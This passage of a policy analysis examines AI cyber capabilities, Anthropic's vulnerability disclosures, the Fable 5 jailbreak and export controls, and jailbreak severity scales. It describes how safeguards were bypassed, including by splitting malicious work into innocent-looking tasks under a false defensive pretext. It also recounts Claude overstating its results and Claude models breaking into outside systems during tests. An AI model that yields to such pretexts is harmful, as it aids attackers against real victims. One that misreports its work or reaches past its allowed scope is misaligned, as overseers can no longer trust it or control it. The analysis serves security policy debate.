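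Xiao, Abbott and colleagues largely avoided this problem in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026) by using flaws in Firefox and the core of Windows that Mozilla and Microsoft had disclosed in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). This is better evidence that the model can work out an attack for itself, which outsiders couldn't establish about GPT-4 in 2024.

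The cost of a finding depends on which expenses are counted. One run that cost less than $50 found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But Anthropic had made about a thousand runs, for just under $20,000 in total, and could not have known which one would succeed. The runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, the average cost was about $500, plus the wages of the people who checked them. Exploits can cost more. Anthropic described two for Linux, one costing less than $1,000 and the other less than $2,000. Each took up to a day, but Anthropic had chosen these two because they showed the model at its best.

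The evidence that the model needs little help is mostly anecdotal. Anthropic's engineers, including some with no formal security training, asked it in the evening to find a way to run code on a remote machine, and had a complete exploit by morning. But an engineer at an AI company has colleagues and software that most beginners lack. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many such requests failed, though they do report other failures. Even after several thousand scans of Linux, the model had found no way to break into a Linux machine over a network, although it could give full control to someone who already had an ordinary account.

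### How many false alarms?

Professional contractors reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports for Anthropic. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 percent of cases and were within one level in 98 percent. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie called these results impressive but incomplete, because they don't measure how often the model flags correct code. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, also criticized the lack of a false-alarm rate and of comparisons with existing tools.

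They had a point, because Anthropic had asked a second copy of the model whether each bug was "real and interesting" and forwarded only the most severe findings. The contractors' answers are good evidence about the reports that software projects would receive, but they don't show how much work it took to filter out the other findings.

Anthropic has since published fuller counts. Coopersmith passed the first of these on to a security mailing list in May (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). The November figures also include flaws found by other Claude models.

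| | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

According to Anthropic (2026), outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and judged 94.2 percent of them real. This largely answers Schneier and Lie, but the figure is generous because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and ones that the maintainers won't fix, for instance because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code. The firms also started with the flaws that looked most serious, so the rate could differ for the more than 31,000 they haven't reviewed. Of the reported flaws, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without this check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

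Claude's severity ratings are less reliable than its overall agreement with the firms suggests. That agreement was still 88 percent in November, but mainly because Claude and the firms usually agreed on which flaws were "high". Claude rated 302 flaws critical, and the firms agreed on 170 of them, or 56 percent. These figures cover only flaws on Anthropic's disclosure list, which leaves out many that reviewers had rejected. In May, Anthropic reported on 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers found that 9 percent weren't real, and confirmed only 62 percent as high or critical.

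Maintainers were even more skeptical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have. That is probably true, but maintainers also know how people use their software, so their ratings are likely a better guide to the danger.

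Garrity also noticed that the list had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, and questioned whether so many of the flaws were real. Duplicates are weak evidence of false alarms, because two reports can describe the same real flaw, but they inflate the totals. Anthropic later found that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates and stopped counting them, which lowered three of its totals between October and November.

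In June, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about the data, because almost none of the flaws had been patched. The share of flaws patched has doubled since then but is still low. A patch is good evidence that a flaw was worth reporting, because a maintainer had to agree and do some work. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that the flaw wasn't real, because volunteers run many of these projects. By November, maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports but patched 629 flaws.

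### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg, who had ended curl's bug bounty in January, received a report on curl in May that someone else had generated for him with Mythos Preview. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg writes that curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about documented behavior. He concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

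If 94 percent of the model's reports were real, and each was independent of the others, the chance of three or more false alarms in five would be about 1 in 500, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A better explanation is that the curl scan was a different task. The model read the code and checked its suspicions by rereading it, apparently without running curl under a crash detector. The definition of a false alarm may also matter, since Stenberg counted reports of documented behavior as false alarms, while a security firm might have counted some of them as real flaws that the maintainer won't fix.

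Stenberg notes that the model also had less left to find, because other AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more for published vulnerabilities. He adds that curl is only one project, and that the report described about 20 ordinary bugs with hardly any false alarms. His experience is good evidence that Mythos Preview was not far ahead of other tools at finding flaws in well-tested code. It provides little evidence about exploits, because nobody asked the model to write one for curl.

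### Sealed findings

In April, Anthropic published hashes of 15 reports and exploits to show that it knew of the flaws it was keeping secret. A hash is a file's fingerprint, computed in this case with SHA-3, a newer function than SHA-1. Nobody can work out the file from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the file, anyone can compute its hash and compare the two. If they match, Anthropic had the file when it published the hash. To cheat, it would have had to find two different files with the same 224-bit hash, which would take about 2¹¹² computations, far more than anyone can do.

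A hash proves almost nothing about the flaw until Anthropic publishes the file behind it, because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the file could be empty. Once the file is public, a reader can test the exploit and confirm that the software was flawed, but can't tell from the file whether the model wrote it, how many attempts that took, or whether another model could have done the same. A company could also publish hashes of a thousand guesses and then publish only the files that turned out to be correct, so it has to account for every hash.

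Anthropic promised to open each hash no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. On July 17, 101 days after the announcement, all 15 were still sealed, including one for a cryptography flaw that had become public on the day of the announcement. The deadline had not passed by then, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has opened them since.

One of these hashes is for a file about a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps cloud customers' systems separate. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has fixed a flaw that Anthropic reported in Firecracker, a program of this kind. The Firecracker flaw resembles the one that Carlini and colleagues described, but readers could confirm that they are the same only if the hashed file were published.

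Anthropic has opened many hashes on a separate list that it started in May. In June, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic hadn't updated the list since its launch and that ten findings were past the 90-day disclosure period. By November 2, the list had 7,349 entries, and Anthropic had published details of dozens of flaws. One of these, in the encryption library wolfSSL, let an attacker forge a certificate for any website.

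According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each file identifies the software and the faulty code, describes how to reproduce the flaw, and includes a hash of the PoC if there is one. Anthropic says it never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding, so outsiders can count its mistakes. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared on the list, so an outsider can only be sure that a file existed by the day its hash became public.

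Some opened files contain much less than an exploit. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-ZQ8AY22X · craftcms/cms* describes a flaw in Craft CMS, a program for managing websites. Claude found the flaw by reading the code, and the report includes no input that triggers it. The flaw has since been fixed, so the report was useful, but it is not evidence that Claude could have exploited the flaw.

### Could another model have done it?

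The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. Schneier and Lie mention this as a reason to doubt how much of an advance Mythos Preview is. But Aisle had picked out the relevant code for its models, while Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in whole projects.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of which contain serious flaws, and a small model flags all five but also 10 percent of the sound functions. The model gets a perfect score if it is tested only on the flawed functions, but on the whole program it also flags about 1,000 sound ones, so only about one alarm in 200 is real. Schneier and Lie themselves cite research in which models that caught nearly every real bug also reported flaws in corrected code. But a crash detector could sort through many of the alarms with little effort, so a small model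 with a good automatic check might still be useful to attackers.

The disagreement over the FreeBSD exploit is about how much human help Opus 4.6 needed to write it. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, Opus 4.6 can reproduce the exploit in four hours. Carlini and colleagues agree that an outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw, but say a person had to guide the model. So Mythos Preview was not the only model that could help someone write this exploit, though it may have been the only one that could write it alone.

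Single examples can't settle how models compare, but two academic benchmarks give better evidence. ExploitBench, described earlier, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. Each model gets the flawed code and the patch, and has up to 300 turns to write an exploit. As of May 2026, every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only those since Opus 4.6 had made progress toward an exploit. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran code of its choice with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the same setup, although one did with two flaws when it used its own company's software.

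For one flaw, the published exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, had discussed the same approach with the author of an earlier exploit, and the two of them had dismissed it as too complicated. This is good evidence that the model wasn't just copying.

ExploitGym covers more software, with 898 known flaws in V8, Linux and many open-source projects. A model has two hours to break into a target and retrieve a secret that the target generates for that attempt, so it can't pass by describing an attack. Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended flaw in 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Including break-ins through other flaws, which are just as useful to an attacker, the totals are 226 and 36. Mythos Preview still failed in about three quarters of the tasks, even though the researchers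 had switched off several standard defenses.

Anthropic ran the Claude models itself in both benchmarks, but ExploitBench's researchers checked the results and transcripts. Both benchmarks start from a known flaw, so they measure how well a model exploits flaws, not how well it finds them. Schneier may therefore be right that Mythos Preview isn't better than other models at finding flaws, as Stenberg's experience also suggests, while Anthropic is right that it was far better at exploiting them. That lead may not last long, since Cheng and colleagues expected in May that equally capable models would become widely available within six to 12 months.

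### A network without defenders

An exploit for one program is usually only a small part of an attack. An intruder may also have to explore the network, steal passwords and move from one machine to another. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested these steps together in a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them.

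Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in three of its ten attempts. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the institute expects that a higher limit would have helped. With ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 percent. The model didn't finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result doesn't show much about its skill with industrial machines.

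The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Even modest defenses could greatly reduce the success rate. Suppose the true success rate is 30 percent, and each of the 32 steps has an independent 5 percent chance of alerting someone who would stop the attack. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed is 0.95³², or about 19 percent, which lowers the overall success rate to about 6 percent. That may still be enough for an attacker who can try many companies. A model that learned to avoid steps likely to raise an alert, which AISI's test did not reward, could also do better.

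Smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money, are easier to test realistically because a simulation can run the same code as the real contract. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that attackers had already robbed, in thefts reported after the models' training data ended. With up to eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The original attackers didn't need Mythos Preview, so the test doesn't show that the model lets people steal money they otherwise couldn't.

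Some evidence from real networks comes from four incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, in which Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. One involved an early version of Opus 4.6, in January 2026, so a model less capable than Mythos Preview was sometimes enough to break into a real system. The incidents prove that some real targets were vulnerable, but they can't be used to estimate how often such an attack would succeed, because the targets weren't chosen as a representative sample. AISI plans to run future tests on networks with monitoring and defenders who respond to an attack.

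## Should a demonstration be enough to restrict an AI model?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted the model based on its own tests and cited no attack carried out with it. Two months later, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off a newer model, Claude Fable 5, for everyone. The order came three days after the model's release and was based mainly on a demonstration that researchers could get around the model's safeguards.

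### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why the company gave Mythos Preview to only 11 launch partners and about 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. The model was better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected other developers, some less careful, to have similar models before long, and it wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in their software first. Anthropic also did not yet have safeguards it trusted to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test new ones on a less capable model. To speed up repairs, it promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

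A company needs less evidence to hold back its own product than a government needs to force it to, because the company is giving up its own sales and can reverse the decision the next day. So it mattered less here that outsiders couldn't check most of Anthropic's findings, which were still secret.

But the decision also hurt the people Anthropic left out. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, co-wrote the two international standards on handling vulnerability reports. In the company's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says that most of the organizations that need AI's help will never qualify for access to a Mythos model. Anthropic partly addressed this on October 6, when it opened three tiers of access to applications from security teams, but a small hospital without a security team still has nobody to apply.

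A head start also helps only to the extent that defenders use it to fix flaws. By November, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to software projects were still unfixed, as far as the company knew, though its count probably misses many repairs that the partners made to their own products. If Cheng and colleagues were right about how soon other models would catch up, the head start was already running out.

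### From release to shutdown in three days

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and send requests for dangerous hacking help to an older, weaker model instead. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Anthropic said that testers had spent 1,000 hours trying to break these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior.

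A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most advanced models to the government before release. Several people told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), the administration had asked Amazon for feedback, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on June 11. Officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review it. The agency replied that it believed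 someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

Officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both models under export controls, which restrict the goods and technology that foreigners can receive. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. That included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

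### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Reuters reporters Freifeld and Shepardson, who saw the letter. Officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too.

According to Coinlive, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, wrote that Anthropic had described Mythos as a "cyber weapon" in need of regulation and was therefore responsible for fixing a hole in the safeguards around it. He also said that the controls were meant to get the bypass fixed and that the government could then lift them, according to the news agency ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026).

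This is a serious argument. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, and then released a newer model of the same class with safeguards. The case for that release depended on the safeguards working, and a bypass seemed to show that they didn't.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. Sacks says Amodei, the company's chief executive, was warned and would neither fix the flaw nor pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in its response. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top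 AI models* (2026) reports the same deadline, also citing a person close to the company. Both accounts may be partly true. If Anthropic's staff thought the bypass was trivial and said so, an official who thought it exposed a weapon could easily have taken that as a refusal.

### The same demonstration from eight other models

On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the technique had turned up only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that all eight of the other models the company tested could produce the exploit demonstration that had alarmed officials. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

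Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result had some outside support. On June 15 dozens of security experts published an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other models could reproduce what the reports described. The letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests, because most of the signers had not read Amazon's report. Anthropic gave the report to Moussouris, who says in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

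The comparison with other models shows that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers almost nothing new. But officials were worried about what else the same technique could have unlocked, which the comparison doesn't address. They told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

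A fairly simple test could settle this. Someone would have to try the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't, and count how often Fable 5 then succeeds. If the NSA ran such a test, it has apparently not published the results.

### The argument for the order

The case for the order borrows from computer security, and it has three premises:

1. If someone demonstrates a serious security flaw, the people responsible should remedy it without waiting for an attack.
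2. A bypass of an AI model's safeguards is a flaw of this kind.
3. Until there is a fix, the remedy is to withdraw the model.

Nearly everyone in the dispute agreed that a demonstrated flaw calls for a remedy. Anthropic thought the bypass was minor but still trained a new classifier to block it. In software, though, the norm also gives makers time to prepare a fix, which is 90 days under Project Zero's policy. Anthropic's side says the company got 90 minutes.

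Officials did have some reason not to rely on the usual private process, because one hardly exists for bypasses. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an article co-written by Adam Gleave, describes developers who listen to reports but dispute how serious a finding is, choose their own timetables and don't promise to act. Gleave gets this response even with the contacts he has as head of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. Software makers behaved much like this in the 1990s, before deadlines became normal.

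### Is a bypass a security flaw?

Amazon's researchers made Fable 5 do something Anthropic forbids, so the bypass exposed a vulnerability in the ordinary sense of the word. But Anthropic forbids many things that are not dangerous.

Anthropic's classifiers can't perfectly tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the company sets them to also block a band of requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who bypasses the classifiers may therefore only get answers to requests within the margin. Anthropic says that every bypass of Fable 5 reported by June 30 stayed within it.

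However, Anthropic's own list of forbidden uses makes that a little less clear. Its explanation of Fable 5's safeguards, published after the model's return, sorts uses into four groups. The most dangerous group includes ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. Writing exploits falls into the next group, which Anthropic calls "high-risk dual use" and also aims to block. One of Amazon's results was code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, so an official could reasonably place it beyond the safety margin. Anthropic calls the incident "a borderline case" of routine defensive work. Moussouris describes the code as scripts for testing patches, which PoCs often are. Whether the code also helps an attacker depends on how much work it would take to turn it into a working exploit.

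Another problem with the premise is that if any bypass were enough to justify withdrawing a model, many of the models on sale would have to be withdrawn. In November 2026, federal auditors got around the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for building an explosive and attacking an electrical grid, according to Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a July test in which the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, so the test reveals little about its safeguards in June.

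A defender of the order could reasonably reply that a bypass matters more on a model with more dangerous abilities behind its safeguards. But that means officials needed evidence about the abilities the bypass unlocked, and much weaker models could match the demonstration they had.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Moussouris's main objection was that the supposed flaw Amazon reported in Fable 5 "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would mainly slow down people who use the model to protect software. To repair a program, a model has to find the mistake, understand why it matters and check that the repair works. An attacker needs much of the same understanding.

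She was partly right. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, so it did find a fix, though an imperfect one. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, the drawback she had predicted. Anthropic hasn't said how many more, so it is hard to know whether this is a nuisance or a serious loss.

Her point can also support the other side. Suppose that a model could find flaws that no other tool could, and that nobody could separate this ability from the ability to repair them. No patch could then remove the danger, and limiting who can use the model might be the only remedy. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for roughly this reason. Regulators in Virginia accepted similar reasoning when they banned the state's WINVote machines, for which they had no patch.

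Even though finding and fixing bugs use the same ability, whether to restrict a model depends on how much it adds to what attackers already have, and on whether defenders or attackers would gain more from it. Moussouris could still oppose the Fable 5 order on these grounds, because she thinks other models would find the same bugs and that foreign and openly available models will match Fable 5 within months.

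She also compared the order with an earlier attempt to control hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among dozens of countries on exports of weapons and of technology with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered defenders who needed to share details of a vulnerability or an ongoing attack with colleagues abroad. A defender might have had to wait for an export license during an emergency. Moussouris joined the US group of technical experts that spent years renegotiating the text and won exemptions for defensive work.

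The comparison is good evidence that officials can harm defenders unintentionally, especially when they rush rules about dual-use technology. It is weaker evidence about whether such controls can work, because attackers can copy intrusion software and pass it on, while Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic and its partners control. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's servers were a very effective chokepoint, since the company disabled both models by midnight. But they couldn't be used to block only foreigners, so the order cut off far more people than it named.

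### Was withdrawal the right remedy?

A restriction is justified only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh its downsides. Withdrawing Fable 5 could prevent very little of the harm that Amazon had demonstrated, because anyone who wanted the same exploit code could get it from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, which stayed available throughout. The withdrawal makes sense only as a precaution against what else the bypass might make possible.

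The restriction had a big advantage as a precaution because the government could easily reverse it. Even on Amazon's report alone, a pause of a few days to run the missing test would have been easy to justify. An 18-day restriction with no published result is harder to justify, and defenders around the world lost their best tool during that time.

Officials could also have asked for a narrower restriction. Fable 5 already routed suspicious requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic might have been able to route all security-related requests there until the review was over. Programmers and scientists could have kept using Fable 5 for everything else. It isn't clear whether anyone proposed this during the calls on June 12.

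Some critics suspected other motives. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its reasons. The evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request that month, so officials were not worried only about Anthropic.

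Warner's complaint about the process has more support. He wanted clear rules that treat every developer alike. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Christopher Padilla, who held a similar job under President George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", Johnson reported in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

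### How the controls ended

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick set three conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards so that officials can test both before release.

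None of this made Fable 5 immune to bypasses, and Anthropic says that immunity is probably impossible for any model. If each try with the old technique still had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and a person who sets off a classifier 99 times is easy to notice. But if the possibility of a bypass was enough to justify the order, the government had almost as much reason to keep it on June 30.

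The government evidently had a less demanding standard by then. According to Anthropic, government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, a few weeks of testing reassured officials more than the new classifier did.

In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while similar models remained available. He may be right, but the government also got the commitments it had asked for, so the reversal doesn't prove that the controls failed.

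### Scoring a bypass

Anthropic and the government had no shared way to rate how serious a bypass was. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Anthropic's draft scores a bypass on four questions:

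- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill does it take to get from the technique to a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

A reviewer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level, except that a bypass with zero capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. The Fable 5 bypass would probably be CJS-0 on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, but it would have a high capability gain and considerable breadth on the account that officials gave Fox Business. The scale therefore wouldn't have settled the argument in June, but it would have shown both sides which test was missing.

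A drawback of adding the scores is that very different bypasses can get the same total. A bypass that greatly helps experts but works on only one flaw might score 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4, while one that helps slightly, works on a few targets and is fairly easy to use and find might score 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. To address this, the draft lets reviewers raise the level but never lower it. They might raise it if the bypass has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if nobody can fix it soon, as when a dangerous ability has no patch.

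*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, published in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes the scale as modeled on CVSS, which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, but the two differ in an important way.

| | CVSS | Draft CJS scale |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | How much harm the flaw could do | How much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do |
| If attackers have another way to do the same thing | The score stays the same | The level can fall to zero |
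| Later adjustment | Evidence about exploits can lower the score from the worst case | Reviewers can only raise the level |

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been rated serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same bypass would be rated CJS-0, although the model does the same thing.

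That makes sense for Log4Shell, because defenders have the scanners too. It makes less sense if the baseline rises because a rival has released a dangerous model. Suppose a bypass of Fable 5 unlocks an ability no other model has, and a month later another company publishes a model with the same ability and no safeguards. The bypass drops to CJS-0 even though attackers are now better equipped. Officials could correctly conclude from the low score that withdrawing Fable 5 would no longer help much, but not that the danger had passed.

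A bypass's discoverability can also change. A bypass that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, which rewards private reporting. But Anthropic itself has found that different people increasingly discover the same software bugs, and the same could happen with bypasses.

Anthropic's CJS scale has at least one competitor. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a bypass from 0 to 10, and 40 percent of the weight depends on how many companies and models it affects. A technique that works on every company's model scores higher because it exposes more systems. On the CJS scale, a bypass loses points if other models can already do what it unlocks.

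In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating, which grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The forum is an industry body made up of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its director Meserole (2026) told Congress in June, so the idea now had much broader backing than when it was one company's draft. By early December the rating was apparently still a proposal, and a government could not decide when to order a withdrawal from a severity level alone.

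### When nobody can withdraw the model

All these remedies depend on the developer still controlling the model. The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that anyone could download and run it. Users would be able to run it without a classifier, so Moonshot had to take any precautions before publishing the weights.

Moonshot, which released the model in October 2026, therefore removed cyberattack material from its training data. Moussouris's point about shared abilities suggests that a model that is very good at reading and repairing code may still be able to work out attacks it hasn't studied. Someone with the weights can also train the model further on the removed material.

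Refusal tests don't measure how much a model would help a real attacker either, because a forbidden answer isn't necessarily a useful one. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) gave models 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer to 44 percent of them, while every closed frontier model did so for less than 16 percent and the best two for less than 1 percent.

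Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. If someone demonstrates a dangerous use of the model now, the company can improve its next one, but it can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

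## Did attacks follow the demonstrations?

Anthropic and the US government both restricted AI models in 2026 because they expected hackers to do to real victims what the models had done in tests. This could mean that people would carry out more attacks with AI's help or, more specifically, that attackers would use the abilities researchers had demonstrated, such as finding unknown flaws and writing exploits for them. By December 2026 the first prediction looked right, but there was much less evidence for the second.

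### An espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Two months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the agent against about 30 organizations and broken into a small number of them. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, including exploring networks, testing for flaws and sorting stolen data. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and telling the model it was helping a security firm with defensive tests.

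The attackers relied mostly on ordinary security-testing tools that anyone can download. Claude also overstated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its output.

Several security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report contained no technical indicators, such as the attackers' IP addresses or file fingerprints, that other companies could have searched for in their own logs. The complaint was fair. Anthropic also had to correct the report's original claim that the attackers made thousands of requests per second. They had made thousands in total, often several per second.

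But indicators would not have settled the most disputed claim, about how much of the work Claude did. An IP address in a victim's log can show that the same attacker was there, but not whether a person or a model chose each step. The evidence for that was in Anthropic's records of the conversations, which outsiders couldn't see.

### "80 percent" of ransomware

A report of an attack can be weaker evidence than a good demonstration. In April 2025, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security released a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. They examined more than 2,800 ransomware incidents, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and attributed about 80 percent to attackers who used AI.

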